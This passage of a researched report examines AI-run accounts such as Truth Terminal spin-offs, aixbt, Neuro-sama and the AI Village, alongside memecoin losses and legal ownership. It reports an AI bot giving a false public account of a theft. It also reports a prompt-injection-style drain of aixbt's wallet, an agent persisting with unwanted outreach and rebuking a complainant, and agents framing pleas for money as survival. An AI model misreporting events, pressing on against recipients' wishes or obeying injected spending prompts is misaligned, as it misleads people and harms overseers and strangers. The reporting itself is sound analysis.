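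At launch, this was mostly a plan. In notes from October 2024, ai16z (2024) listed the goal of having the AI make transactions itself, "not just have humans execute actions on his behalf". Another project document, *Marc AIndreeson*, specifies that the scoring system would at first make only simulated trades and hold no tokens. On 1 November, ElizaOS (2024) reported that "partners" now managed the fund's X account. So while the fund was becoming famous as AI-run, people were apparently making any real trades and running its main account. The project did have a separate AI character on X, @degenspartanai, with its own coin.

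The fund may have become more automated later. Yu and colleagues list it as one of three projects, out of the ten they studied, that actively traded pooled money. But they couldn't tell whether a program or a person had started any given trade, because a blockchain records only that the trade was signed with the wallet's key.

The token's price had little to do with what the fund owned. At its peak in January 2025, ai16z had a market capitalisation of $2.72 billion, while its treasury never held more than $23 million. Buyers at the peak paid about $118 for every dollar in the fund. By the end of November 2025 the treasury held $138,957. Yu and colleagues still show the fund with a trading profit, and their method treats tokens moved to another wallet as sold, so the drop doesn't mean the fund had lost the rest.

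In January 2025, Andreessen Horowitz demanded that the fund change its name, and it became ElizaOS, the same name as its software. That autumn the fund replaced its 1.1 billion tokens with 11 billion new ones. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* summarises a proposed class action from April 2026, which alleges that only 60% of the new tokens went to existing holders and the rest to insiders. On those figures, someone who owned 1% of the old tokens would own 0.6% of the new ones without having sold any. The suit, which names Walters and his company Eliza Labs among the defendants, also alleges that people operated the supposedly autonomous AI. The project's own notes support that claim for the first weeks, but the suit's claims remain allegations.

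### aixbt: a market commentator that lost $100,000

aixbt launched on Virtuals in late 2024 with its own coin. The model wrote market commentary and trade suggestions, drawing on social media and blockchain data. Yu and colleagues class it as an adviser, not a trader, and found only $3,393 under its management in November 2025. An account known for telling people what to buy had very little of its own money at stake.

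In March 2025, a thief took 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, from aixbt. The thief got into the dashboard the operators used to run the bot and queued two prompts telling it to send the money, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. rxbt, who maintains the bot, told The Block that the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation" (*AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*, 2025). Many observers first assumed that a stranger had talked the model into it on X. The account encouraged this assumption by posting that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon", according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*.

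If rxbt is right, the control panel failed and the model followed instructions from its operators' dashboard, as it was built to do. rxbt had a reason to prefer this explanation, because a bot that any stranger could talk out of $100,000 would be bad for the coin. But rxbt's version fits the reported details better than the account's own post does. The post is weak evidence because a language model can produce a fluent explanation of an event without any record of what happened. The account also wrongly put the total loss at 30 ether.

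The operators had still made a poor design choice by connecting the prompt to the wallet so directly that anyone who could write the prompt could spend the money without seeing the key. A spending limit, or required human approval for large payments, could have prevented most of the loss even after the break-in. Digital Money Box's *Hacker breaks into AI crypto bot aixbt’s dashboard to snatch 55 ETH* lists rxbt's repairs as new servers, new keys and a pause in access to the dashboard.

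### Zerebro: the founder who staged his death

Jeffy Yu (a different Yu from the researcher) and Agustín Cortes presented Zerebro as a "jailbroken" AI agent that posted on several platforms, made creative works and used crypto services with little human help. They also announced ZerePy, a kit for building similar agents, and Zentients, a website where anyone could launch an agent with its own coin. People would need ZEREBRO to buy those coins, much as buyers on Virtuals need VIRTUAL.

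Investor Jonathan Beckwith's *Complaint for Damages*, a proposed class action filed in February 2026, alleges that the founders never built a working agent. It also alleges that they got a large share of the tokens for free and secretly traded through a network of wallets to make the market look busy while selling to the public. These allegations are also unproven.

The claim that no agent ever worked may go too far. A program that sends a model's text to X is easy to build, as Eliza's eleven lines show, so it would be odd for the founders to fake one by hand. In early 2025, Gao and colleagues also asked developers to compare Eliza with other open-source kits, including ZerePy, although that doesn't show how well ZerePy worked. Beckwith describes the published code as little more than placeholder files. A programmer should be able to settle this dispute fairly easily by checking the code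 that Jeffy Yu publicly linked to in December 2024. The allegations about secret trading matter more to buyers and are equally serious whether or not the agent worked.

In May 2025, with the token far below its high, Jeffy Yu published an essay proposing "legacoins", memecoins that would define the legacy of people who had died. Days later, his X account announced that a "deadman's switch" had launched his own legacoin, and an obituary appeared online, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Founder of Zerebro token fakes his death, promotes new "legacy" coin*. A reporter from The San Francisco Standard found him alive at his parents' house, according to Protos' *Zerebro founder Jeffy Yu faked his suicide*. His legacoin had risen from a tenth of a cent to 31 cents, and then fell to about one cent.

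CryptoRank's *Zerebro's founder Jeffy Yu doxed and found alive in his parents' house* reports that Zerebro's own X account was suspended after the scandal, and cites estimates that Yu had sold up to $1.4 million of his assets. If the scandal was the reason for the suspension, Zerebro lost its audience because of something its founder did, not the quality of the model's posts. The Virtuals team's advice about founders also looks less reassuring, because Yu used his real name, gave interviews and advertised his technical background, and buyers may have trusted him more for it.

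### Lobstar Wilde: a gift of 52 million tokens

By early 2026 the boom was long over, but an account could still gain followers and a crypto coin in a weekend. Nick Pash, whom ForkLog identifies as an OpenAI employee, created the agent Lobstar Wilde and ran it on software called OpenClaw. He wrote about it under the name pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. In February he gave the agent an X account, a wallet holding $50,000 and the ability to trade, and told it to have fun.

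Its coin came about much as Truth Terminal's did. Strangers created it without asking Pash. They sent 5% of the supply to the bot's wallet and directed the creator's trading fees there too, so the bot earned money from every trade. It made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin, sending it to someone who had begged for money in the replies, and posting a haughty remark about them.

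On 22 February a stranger asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The bot sent 52 million tokens, everything it had, which Pash valued at $450,000. His explanation goes like this:

1. The agent's session had crashed that morning because of a tool name longer than the 200 characters the model provider allowed. Pash had to start a new one.
2. Files describing its character and tools survived. Its knowledge that the wallet already held 5% of the coin didn't, because that had only ever been in the old conversation.
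3. Pash told it to catch up by reading the old logs. From these it picked up the habit of giving tokens to beggars, but not the wallet's balance.
4. It bought about $300 worth of the coin, checked the balance only afterwards, and treated all 52 million tokens as the purchase.

At Pash's valuation, $300 would have bought about 35,000 tokens, so the gift was roughly 1,500 times too large. Nobody had broken in, unlike in the aixbt theft. The model was wrong about its situation, an easy mistake because the software had lost the one fact the model needed. Checking the balance before and after the purchase would have caught the error.

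The recipient sold the tokens for about $40,000, according to *AI bot’s tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*. That is about nine cents per dollar of paper value.

The mistake brought the account a lot of publicity. The bot's post about it had 600,000 impressions, the coin's price rose 32%, and the account had 17,000 followers by the end of the day. Some of them would have followed anyway, since the account had gained thousands within hours of opening. Pash also reports that the wallet grew from $50,000 to over $300,000 in three days, and he attributes much of its income to trading fees. If fees of 0.3% supplied the whole increase, people must have traded more than $80 million worth of the coin, when he valued its entire supply at about $9 million. That is possible during heavy trading, because the same tokens can change hands many times a day, but the fee may also have been higher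 or the total may include tokens at their paper value.

People on X suspected a stunt, and they have a reason to, since the coin benefited. But Pash's explanation is detailed and somewhat embarrassing for a professional engineer, and it describes a specific bug that others could look for. The crashed session's logs are his, and his explanation would be easier to believe if someone independent had them.

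The table below compares the four accounts. For three of them it gives the number of wallets, a poor substitute for followers because many holders never read a post. Zerebro's market capitalisation comes from The Defiant's *Zerebro Co-Founder Jeffy Yu Found Alive After Faked Death*.

| Account | Audience | Token value | What the model did | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 101,025 holders, November 2025 (Yu and colleagues) | $2.72 billion at its peak in January 2025; 92% lower by March (ClaimDepot) | Scored members' tips, at first with simulated trades | Managed the main X account and, early on, any real trades | New name, new token, lawsuit |
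| aixbt | 421,080 holders, November 2025 (Yu and colleagues) | 9 cents a token after the theft in March 2025 (Digital Money Box) | Wrote market commentary and trade suggestions | Ran the dashboard that a thief got into | Lost about $106,000 |
| Zerebro | 222,433 wallets that had held the token (Yu and colleagues) | $44 million in May 2025 (The Defiant) | Posted and made creative works, by its founders' account | Promoted the token and, allegedly, traded it in secret | X account suspended, lawsuit |
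| Lobstar Wilde | 17,000 followers, February 2026 (pashpashpash) | About $9 million in February 2026, from Pash's valuation | Posted, bought tokens and gave them away | Funded and restarted the agent; strangers made the coin | Gave away 52 million tokens and gained followers |

### What the token holders made

Yu and colleagues calculated the gains and losses of 925,323 wallets that had held any of eleven agent tokens on Solana, including ai16z, Zerebro and GOAT. They matched each wallet's sales to its earliest purchases and valued any remaining tokens at the latest price. By the end of February 2026, 62% of the wallets had lost money and 28% had made a profit.

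A small share of wallets made most of the profit. The top 1% of profitable wallets, 2,590 in all, gained $1.81 billion, or about $700,000 each. The other 256,000 or so averaged about $1,600. One ai16z wallet made $158 million, while the median ai16z wallet lost $3.93.

That median suggests that the typical buyer gambled only a small amount. But the average loss among losing wallets was about $4,200, so some people lost a great deal. The largest losses from single wallets were tens of millions of dollars, though a wallet that big may belong to an exchange that holds tokens for thousands of customers.

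As a group, the wallets lost $191.7 million. This figure is less reliable than the others because the method treats free tokens as if they had been bought at the market price. If a founder received free tokens trading at 50 cents and sold them at 60, the study would record a gain of 10 cents a token, when he had made 60. The study therefore probably understates what insiders earned and may overstate the group's total loss.

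The timing of the peaks also suggests that the agents' own work had little effect on prices. Of the seven tokens in the study that belonged to ElizaOS agents, five peaked between 3 and 14 January 2025. If buyers had been responding to how well each agent traded or posted, the peaks should have been more spread out. General enthusiasm for AI coins explains the clustering better. Falling crypto prices explain only part of the later crash. $100 of SOL bought at its high in the study period was worth $46 at its low, while $100 of the average agent token, bought at its high, ended up worth about $7.

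### Did the market calls make money?

People could follow aixbt's suggestions without owning its coin, so the holders' losses don't show whether its advice was any good. Yu and colleagues didn't test the advice, but they cite experiments in which language models traded on their own. In one, most of the models failed to beat buying and holding a set of large American stocks over four months. Those experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The team behind Eliza also told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

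A fair test of an account's calls would include every post that recommended a coin, even those the account later deleted. It would start from the price about a minute after each post, when a follower could realistically have bought, and compare the coin's return over the next day and the next month with the return on SOL. Starting from the price before the post would overstate the account's skill, because followers' own buying can raise the price. If a popular account's followers had spent the $500,000 that lifted Foghorn's price by more than a third, its call would have looked very good on a chart even though nothing about the coin had changed. The first followers to buy could have sold at a profit to the later ones, and an operator who knew what the next post would recommend could have bought before any of them.

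## Do AI-run accounts gain audiences and money without a coin?

Truth Terminal's follower counts don't separate people who liked its posts from people who came for the GOAT coin. Accounts that don't depend on a coin avoid this problem. Strangers can make a coin out of anything popular, so this section considers whether an account's income came from a coin, not whether one exists. Any income the accounts below earned came from subscriptions, donations and small jobs, which give the payer nothing to resell at a profit.

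### Neuro-sama

Neuro-sama is an animated character that plays games, sings and chats on the streaming site Twitch. A language model writes the character's lines. In January 2026, Neuro-sama became the most subscribed-to streamer on the site, according to Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026).

A programmer who calls himself Vedal created Neuro-sama and runs it on his channel, vedal987. Net Influencer's *AI-Generated Streamer Neuro-sama Becomes Twitch’s Most-Subscribed Channel* (2026) reports that separate AI systems produce the character's speech, movements and gameplay. Viewers type messages and the character answers aloud. This is similar to replying to posts on X, but doing it live leaves much less time to choose among drafts.

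Deltia's Gaming reports that Vedal improved Neuro-sama's filters and set up a moderation team that watches the streams and oversees upcoming responses. A moderator who sees a line before the character speaks it may be able to block it, but has little time to read twenty alternatives while thousands of people wait. Human choice therefore probably adds less to Neuro-sama's individual jokes than it could to Truth Terminal's. Vedal influences the character more by building and changing the program, which he had been doing for about two years by December 2024.

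The best figures on the channel's income come from an event Twitch calls a Hype Train, which starts when viewers buy an unusual number of subscriptions and Bits, Twitch's virtual currency. Each further level takes more spending to reach. On 1 January 2025, Neuro-sama's viewers reached level 111, beating the previous record of 106. They bought 84,904 subscriptions and 1,201,225 Bits within several hours, and Tubefilter estimates that Vedal earned over $200,000. About $12,000 of that came from Bits, which leaves a little over $2 for each subscription. The estimated total is in cash and is about four times what Andreessen gave Truth Terminal.

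The stream that day also involved human effort. The Hype Train took place during a "subathon", a stream with a timer that viewers extend by paying. PCGamesN reports that Anny, the artist who designed the character's appearance, joined to rally viewers when the timer was running low, and the Hype Train began soon afterwards.

A year later the viewers broke their own record by reaching level 126. TechRadar's *Twitch’s most subscribed streamer is not human* reports more than 160,000 active subscribers for Neuro-sama and about 74,000 for Jynxzi, the top human streamer. Net Influencer gives Neuro-sama 162,000 on 2 January 2026, and Colombo (2026), in *An AI-powered VTuber has become the top Twitch streamer*, gives 296,482 four days later. A different way of counting probably doesn't explain the jump, because Colombo's figure for Jynxzi, 76,028, is only slightly higher than TechRadar's.

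Gifts probably explain why subscriptions outnumbered viewers at the 2025 event. Viewers can buy many subscriptions at a time for other people, and they bought more than five for every person watching at the peak, though some viewers will have come and gone. A subscriber count taken during such a spree shows how much fans are willing to spend but exaggerates how many fans there are. The channel's nearly 700,000 followers in January 2025 are a better guide to the breadth of its audience, although following costs nothing.

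Animated characters run by people also draw crowds. Teams of people write the captions for virtual influencers, and on Twitch a person usually performs live behind a cartoon figure. The Information profiled one such character, Ironmouse, the first female streamer to pass 100,000 paying subscribers. Neuro-sama therefore entered a format that human performers had already made popular, with viewers who were used to paying cartoon characters. Some viewers surely pay for Neuro-sama because it is a machine, but the subscription figures can't show how many.

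### The AI Village

The AI Village comes closer to showing what agents can do without a human promoter. Sage, which Willison describes as a non-profit loosely affiliated with the effective altruism movement, started the project in April 2025. It gave four agents a computer each, internet access and a shared chat room, and asked them to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. The agents ran for about two hours a day over 30 days, and anyone could watch live or replay the sessions.

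The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. The four agents worked 60 hours each, so each raised an average of about $8 an hour.

The agent Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page, opened a Twitter account, sent a press release and answered questions from the public. Its Twitter account gained hundreds of followers and was the group's only working social media campaign. Another agent, o1, was collecting points on Reddit so that it could post in the relevant forums, until Reddit suspended it for being a bot.

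The chat room was open to viewers that year, who both helped and hindered the agents. They got agents to make computer games, watch cat videos and tutor someone in maths in Spanish. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to donors and invented the address, someone had to point out that it didn't exist. Staff also replaced weaker models with newer ones, urged the agents to write fewer planning documents, and asked one particularly unhelpful agent to go to sleep. People steered the agents a lot, but mostly in what they worked on. Tekofsky doesn't describe anybody choosing among drafts of their tweets, which was Ayrey's main job.

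On 2 April 2026 Sage gave a new group of more capable agents the same task. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) records that they raised $510 from 17 donors for Doctors Without Borders, about a quarter of the previous total. They produced much more material, including a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos, two games and a poem that donors could unlock. On Twitter, GPT-5.4 ended with barely ten followers.

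Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the fall in donations mainly to the audience. People watching the agents were the main source of donations in 2025, but in 2026 the chat was closed to them and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which rarely have money to give to charity. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, a single Claude Opus agent wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

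By the second fundraiser, Sage also required the agents to get permission before contacting people unsolicited. At Christmas 2025 it had told them to do random acts of kindness, and they sent unwanted thank-you emails to strangers, including the programmer Rob Pike. One of the agents described the permission rule in a blog post, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026). The approval tool lost a day's worth of requests because of a bug.

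Too much changed between the two fundraisers for the totals to show whether newer models are better or worse at raising money, as Tekofsky acknowledges. The comparison would have been more informative if Sage had run the same agents for two weeks with the chat open and two weeks with it closed. Tekofsky's explanation is still the most plausible, because the agents' output rose while donations and followers fell.

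Even the closed chat didn't keep people out entirely. A supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. The same supporter found broken links, suggested making a game and pointed out that a generator of thank-you letters was misleading. A member of staff told the agents that their target was wrong, since they had been celebrating beating $232, the total from just one of the 2025 donation pages. (A language model wrote AI Digest's summary of these events, and it carries a warning about possible errors, so the anecdotes are less certain than the totals.)

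In November 2025 Sage also gave the Village's agents the goal of starting blogs and finding readers. AI Digest (2025) reports that they had thoughtful exchanges with human readers but lost nine days to a software problem.

*My pitch for the AI Village* announces a $100,000 donation to the project, about fifty times what its agents raised in 2025. The donor was paying for a chance to learn how agents behave, which is valuable even when they raise very little.

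### ColonistOne's letters

Unlike Sage's agents, which had an audience from the start, ColonistOne mostly wrote to people who had never heard of it. Jack Parnell, a software developer in Norfolk, England, set it up in February 2026 to market The Colony, a social media platform for AI agents. It runs on a Claude Opus model, and its memory is about 460 notes stored on Parnell's computer.

ColonistOne sent 2,150 emails between 1 June and 3 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*. About 50 were story pitches to journalists. Nearly all the others asked researchers whether one of ColonistOne's results was already known in their field and, if so, what to read. About 60 researchers replied, or just under 3%. Some were angry, some told it to stop writing, some tried to break it and others answered in detail. One professor complained directly to Parnell, and ColonistOne then emailed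 the professor to object to this "escalation strategy".

Parnell told the newspaper, "I didn't stop him from emailing," and said he wanted to give the agent creative autonomy. He had many chances to change his mind, because ColonistOne works only when he starts a session, and the letters must have gone out on at least 43 days, given the limit of 50 emails a day that the agent reported. The agent also said that Parnell rarely tells it what to write, which is plausible but hard to check because its detailed session logs disappear after 30 days.

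The letters offered nothing for sale, and Parnell pays $80 to $100 a month to run the agent. If the letters had been its only work over those three months, each reply would have cost him $4 or $5. That is a low price for a reply from an academic, but Parnell had asked for marketing, and most academics have little use for a social network for bots. The best marketing result may have been the newspaper interview, which named the platform. The agent got the interview partly because it had sent so many emails.

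ColonistOne tells people that it is an AI, and this sometimes counts against it. It also posts as Colin Easton, with a notice that an AI agent is writing. One of these posts, *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach*, describes how ColonistOne sent a tip to a newsletter with around 450,000 subscribers and a bot there blocked its whole email domain. An agent that hid that it was an AI might have got through, at least for a while.

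### The agents that beg for $20

In late summer 2026, journalists and academics began receiving emails from AI agents asking for paid work. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the technology site Futurism got more than a dozen in six weeks. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the writer Ernie Smith describes getting over a dozen in three days, most offering to do research for about $25. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, estimated he had received about 40 in a week.

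The agents come from iLands, a platform that PawLogic, a start-up founded by former ByteDance executive Kaixin Tang, opened to the public in July 2026. Users create an agent with a name and a personality in a phone app, and it then operates largely by itself. iLands listed more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). *Искусственный интеллект научился попрошайничать* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, over 700 agents have their own X accounts, which is less than 1% of the total.

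Each agent has a balance of "tokens", which are a computing budget, not a cryptocurrency. According to PawLogic's announcement, *iLands launches* (2026), agents use up tokens by thinking, communicating and using tools, and an agent that runs out goes dormant until somebody adds more. Agents can earn tokens by working and can give them to one another. The announcement describes no market where speculators could trade the tokens, so the platform is a case without a coin.

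Tang apologised to Sebo and wrote, "Our review found no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails" (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). No outsider seems to have checked the review, but it may well be accurate, since PawLogic didn't need to tell any agent to beg. It built a system in which agents need tokens to keep running, gave them email and left them to work out how to get tokens. Language models are trained on many stories about characters who will die unless somebody helps them, so a model whose prompt contains a shrinking balance is likely to write pleas for money. PawLogic describes scarcity as "a natural constraint" in its announcement, but the company chose the constraint and could remove it.

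The rule also makes the emails more dramatic than the facts justify. A dormant agent keeps its history and possessions, and anyone willing to pay can wake it up. But an agent called Yun, whose profile picture appears to show a child, wrote to Futurism that its token budget "drains with every action, which makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me".

Yun had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 from outside the platform, and its advertised service had received no orders in 26 days. Much of what the agents sell has no obvious buyer. Koebler lists offers to describe surveillance footage, find small errors in out-of-print maps and explain what an AI agent is. Others offer more ordinary products. *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes an agent that asked to advertise a five-page Dungeons & Dragons adventure. Even PawLogic's announcement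 includes an agent that spent most of its earnings learning to draw buildings, made almost nothing from the drawings and went dormant.

An agent called Pip did better. On 9 September it emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, asking for small paid jobs and saying it had funds for about two and a half months. Shevlin posted the email on X. Newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* reports that one reader then gave Pip a $20 job, and the next day another paid it $50 to describe what it is like to be an AI agent. The article relies on iLands for these sums. Pip got the money because Shevlin showed its email to his followers. Andreessen had done the same for Truth Terminal, on a much larger scale.

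Some agents outside iLands have direct orders to make money. The security expert Bruce Schneier received an email from one of them. According to the email, the agent's operator had given it a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to reach $10. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces the message, which also mentions a rule against claiming to be human.

### What goes with success?

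| Case | Audience | Income | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-sama | nearly 700,000 followers in January 2025 | over $200,000 from one event, by estimate | Built the program, moderated its output, rallied viewers |
| AI Village, 2025 | hundreds of Twitter followers | $1,984 for charity | Talked with the agents, corrected errors, redirected their work |
| AI Village, 2026 | barely ten Twitter followers | $510 for charity | Set the task, approved outreach, gave occasional advice |
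| ColonistOne | about 60 replies to 2,150 emails | nothing from the letters | Started and paid for each session |
| iLands agents | thousands of strangers' inboxes at most, by the reports so far | $70 for Pip; no orders for Yun in 26 days | Created the agents and set the rules on tokens |

All of these projects told people they were dealing with an AI, so disclosure can't explain why some did so much better than others. It didn't prevent success, since Neuro-sama has fans who know they are watching an AI. Accounts that disclose their use of AI may still fare differently from accounts that hide it, but the hidden ones are hard to study. An AI label can also be false, as on Moltbook, where people could pose as agents.

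The amount of human work matches the results much better. The account with a full-time developer and a moderation team earned the most, and the agents that people mostly left alone earned the least. But some of this work may be a result of success. Vedal needs moderators because he has so many viewers, whose payments also let him afford the moderators. A large team also wouldn't have found Yun many customers, because nobody wanted the service.

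Another difference is whether the audience had chosen to be there. Neuro-sama's viewers and the Village's donors had come to watch, could talk to the agents (in the Village, only in 2025) and could see their money change a timer or a fundraising total. The researchers who heard from ColonistOne and the iLands agents had not asked to be contacted. Each email also makes recipients more likely to ignore or block the next, an effect the sender doesn't see. iLands added an unsubscribe link within weeks of the first complaints.

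The pattern rests on five projects in the table that differ in almost every other way, so it is suggestive at best. It also fits the accounts with coins. A coin gives people a financial reason to watch, and the sums can be far larger. Lobstar Wilde's wallet, for example, reportedly grew by more than $250,000 in three days.

Much of the money that AI-run accounts earned without a coin came from people paying for the novelty of dealing with an AI. Pip earned more for describing its existence than for its ordinary job, and the Village's second fundraiser did worse than its first partly because agents had become familiar. Novelty alone doesn't explain Neuro-sama's success, because its viewers set a new spending record three years after it first appeared, when millions of people were already talking to chatbots every day.

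## Who owns the money, and who answers for the posts?

Holding a wallet's key gives someone control of the money in it but doesn't make them the owner. The thief who got into aixbt's dashboard could move its ether without owning it. The owners courts recognise are humans and organisations that the law treats as persons, such as companies. A language model is neither, so anything in an AI-run account's wallet belongs to someone else.

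### Who owns Truth Terminal's wallet?

Ayrey, who managed the wallet and took part in the decision to sell the Fartcoin, is most likely the owner. The donations are less clear because strangers sent tokens "to the bot", and a gift needs a recipient who can own it, which the bot can't. A court might decide that the donors had given the tokens to Ayrey outright, or that he must use them for the donors' intended purpose, if it could determine that purpose. Andreessen avoided the problem by naming both the account and Ayrey as recipients of his grant.

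If Ayrey personally owns the tokens, his creditors can claim them, his heirs will inherit them, and he can spend them on himself. He promised in October 2024 to move the wallet into a trust or something similar, and ChainCatcher reported a few months later that a foundation existed. The planned owner is a body called the Truth Collective. Its legal form is unclear, and so is whether it held the assets by October 2026.

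In a trust, trustees own the property and must use it for beneficiaries or for a purpose that the law allows. A chatbot would make a poor beneficiary because it can't go to court if the trustees misuse the money. The nearest precedent may be the pet trust, which many American states permit. Someone leaves money for the care of a dog, and a person can sue if the trustee spends it on something else. A foundation has no owners, and its board must follow the purposes in its founding document. Those purposes need to be specific. An aim such as securing "AI's Future", the wording in the headline of Jakobson's report on the Fartcoin sale, would allow a board to spend the money on nearly anything.

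Either form could protect the tokens from Ayrey's creditors, but neither would make Truth Terminal an owner. The people in charge could agree to follow the model's suggestions but would still be responsible for the results.

Outsiders could check the Truth Collective's progress by looking for a registration that names its board, a document transferring the assets to it, and a wallet that requires several people's keys to spend funds. Without such a wallet, the Collective could legally own the tokens while Ayrey continued to control them alone.

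### Could an AI system become an owner?

Legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, able to hold its own rights and duties. They have already done this for companies everywhere, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they caused. Hundreds of AI experts objected in an open letter.

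The practical argument for legal personality is that it would give victims someone to sue when a system does harm that no person chose. If Marta's account, Lighthouse Keeper, were a legal person and owned its wallet, people who lost money because of its posts could claim compensation from that wallet. Legal personality would also let an account sign contracts and keep what it earned. But software such as trading programs already makes contracts on behalf of people and companies without needing to be a legal person.

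The main objection to legal personality is that it would mostly benefit the people behind the system. Suppose Lighthouse Keeper is a legal person with $500 in its wallet. It praises Foghorn in its posts, Marta sells $200,000 of her own Foghorn to the account's readers, and the price collapses. If the law treats the account as the promoter, the readers can sue a chatbot with $500, whereas under existing law they would sue Marta.

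In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that giving responsibility to anything people can manufacture and quickly copy would make it "just a vector of power for capital". For example, Marta could set up 400 Lighthouse Keepers within a week, each with its own nearly empty wallet.

Defenders of legal personality for AI can reply that companies have the same defect. Anyone can register one cheaply, and its shareholders usually risk only what they put in. Societies accept this because it encourages investment, and courts can make owners pay when they have abused the company form ("piercing the corporate veil"). Lawmakers could also require an electronic person to carry insurance or keep a minimum reserve.

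That is a good reply, but it relies on courts being able to tell when a human was directing the account. The best evidence is often the rejected drafts, which the operator has. Punishment also works differently, because a company's directors can go to prison, whereas a fine would deter a model only if somebody had built it to avoid losing money. Bryson isn't persuaded by the comparison with corporations, and writes that they "are also not people".

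She also makes a broader claim, that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, so giving one legal personality would "break justice and democracy". This is less convincing. New Zealand has given legal personality to a river, which isn't a human being's peer either, and is still a democracy. Legal personality comes in degrees, so an AI could have the right to own a wallet without the right to vote. Her point about copying is stronger, because someone could make a thousand copies of an AI overnight and have them advertise a coin, which isn't possible with a river.

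In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert proposes giving AI systems limited legal recognition in high-stakes areas such as financial services while keeping humans ultimately accountable. He points out that lawmakers have often created new legal persons for practical reasons, more than from any belief in moral agency. But this would seem to add little for an account like Truth Terminal. If a human remains accountable, a regulator can impose registration and reserve requirements on that human directly. A separate legal person would keep the bot's money apart from the operator's, but a foundation can already do that.

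Some legal scholars think an operator could give an AI control of a company without a new law. Shawn Bayern has argued that someone in the United States could create a limited liability company, put an AI system in charge of it and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Critics consider this a strained reading of the law.

Claims that a program holds a formal position also deserve some suspicion. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board. Hong Kong law did not recognise such appointments, and the managing partner later conceded that the firm had treated the program only as an observer.

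### Is a memecoin a security?

An operator's duties when promoting a coin depend partly on what kind of asset it is. American law has strict rules for securities, such as shares. For example, people who are paid to praise a security must disclose the payment. On 27 February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that memecoins generally aren't securities. Winston & Strawn's *SEC Staff Under New Administration Issues Statement* (2025) quotes their description of memecoins as "akin to collectibles", with little or no use and a value that comes mainly from demand and speculation.

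The legal test behind this view is whether people put money into a common venture and expect to profit from other people's work. Someone who buys shares in a bakery relies on the bakers' work to make a profit, while a joke coin's buyer is mostly betting that demand for it will soon rise.

Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* that most memecoins now fall outside both federal securities law and the SEC's power to act against fraud. They consider it an open question who will oversee the coins instead. The SEC staff's view could also change. JD Supra's *SEC Staff Says Meme Coins Are Not Securities* emphasises that this view is neither a law nor a Commission rule. Morrison Foerster's *SEC’s Corporation Finance Staff says the offer and sale of “Meme Coins”* (2025) says the view applies only under certain circumstances and departs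 from the SEC's position under two earlier chairs, who held that securities law covered most digital assets.

GOAT fits the staff's description well, since it had no business behind it and nobody promised to build one. The ai16z and Zerebro tokens fit less well. Walters presented ai16z as a fund, and Zerebro's founders, according to the investor suing them, told buyers that their token would rise if their platform succeeded. Buyers who believed this expected to profit from the founders' work, so either token might count as a security even if everybody called it a memecoin. Oddly, this means that securities law gives the least protection to buyers of coins with no business behind them.

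### Praising a coin you own

Lying to sell something can be illegal even when the thing being sold isn't a security. States have their own laws on fraud and deceptive selling, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising nationally. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, advertisers should disclose any connection between an endorser and a seller that would affect how much weight people give the endorsement. Since 2023 the guides have also covered endorsers that only appear to be people, so an operator can't avoid them by having an invented character endorse the product. The guides explain how the FTC applies the general ban on deception and aren't a separate law.

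Marta's first hundred days, when she picked posts that promoted a coin she planned to sell, would be a fairly easy case. Readers would want to know about her stake before buying, so she should have disclosed it in the posts themselves. She would be responsible for the posts even though a model wrote every word, because she chose which ones to publish.

Proving fraud would be harder for the second hundred days, when a program did the posting. A fraud claim normally requires showing that the defendant knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and Marta may not have read the posts. But New York's law on deceptive acts doesn't require proof of intent to deceive. And once she noticed that her account kept promoting a coin she owned, letting it continue would be her decision.

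It is less clear how these rules would apply to Truth Terminal, because Ayrey said his GOAT tokens were gifts. He disclosed his holding ten days after the bot endorsed the coin. Whether he should have disclosed it sooner depends on when the tokens arrived and who sent them. Tokens from a trader hoping for more posts about GOAT would look a lot like payment, unlike a gift from a grateful fan a week after the endorsement.

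### Two lawsuits

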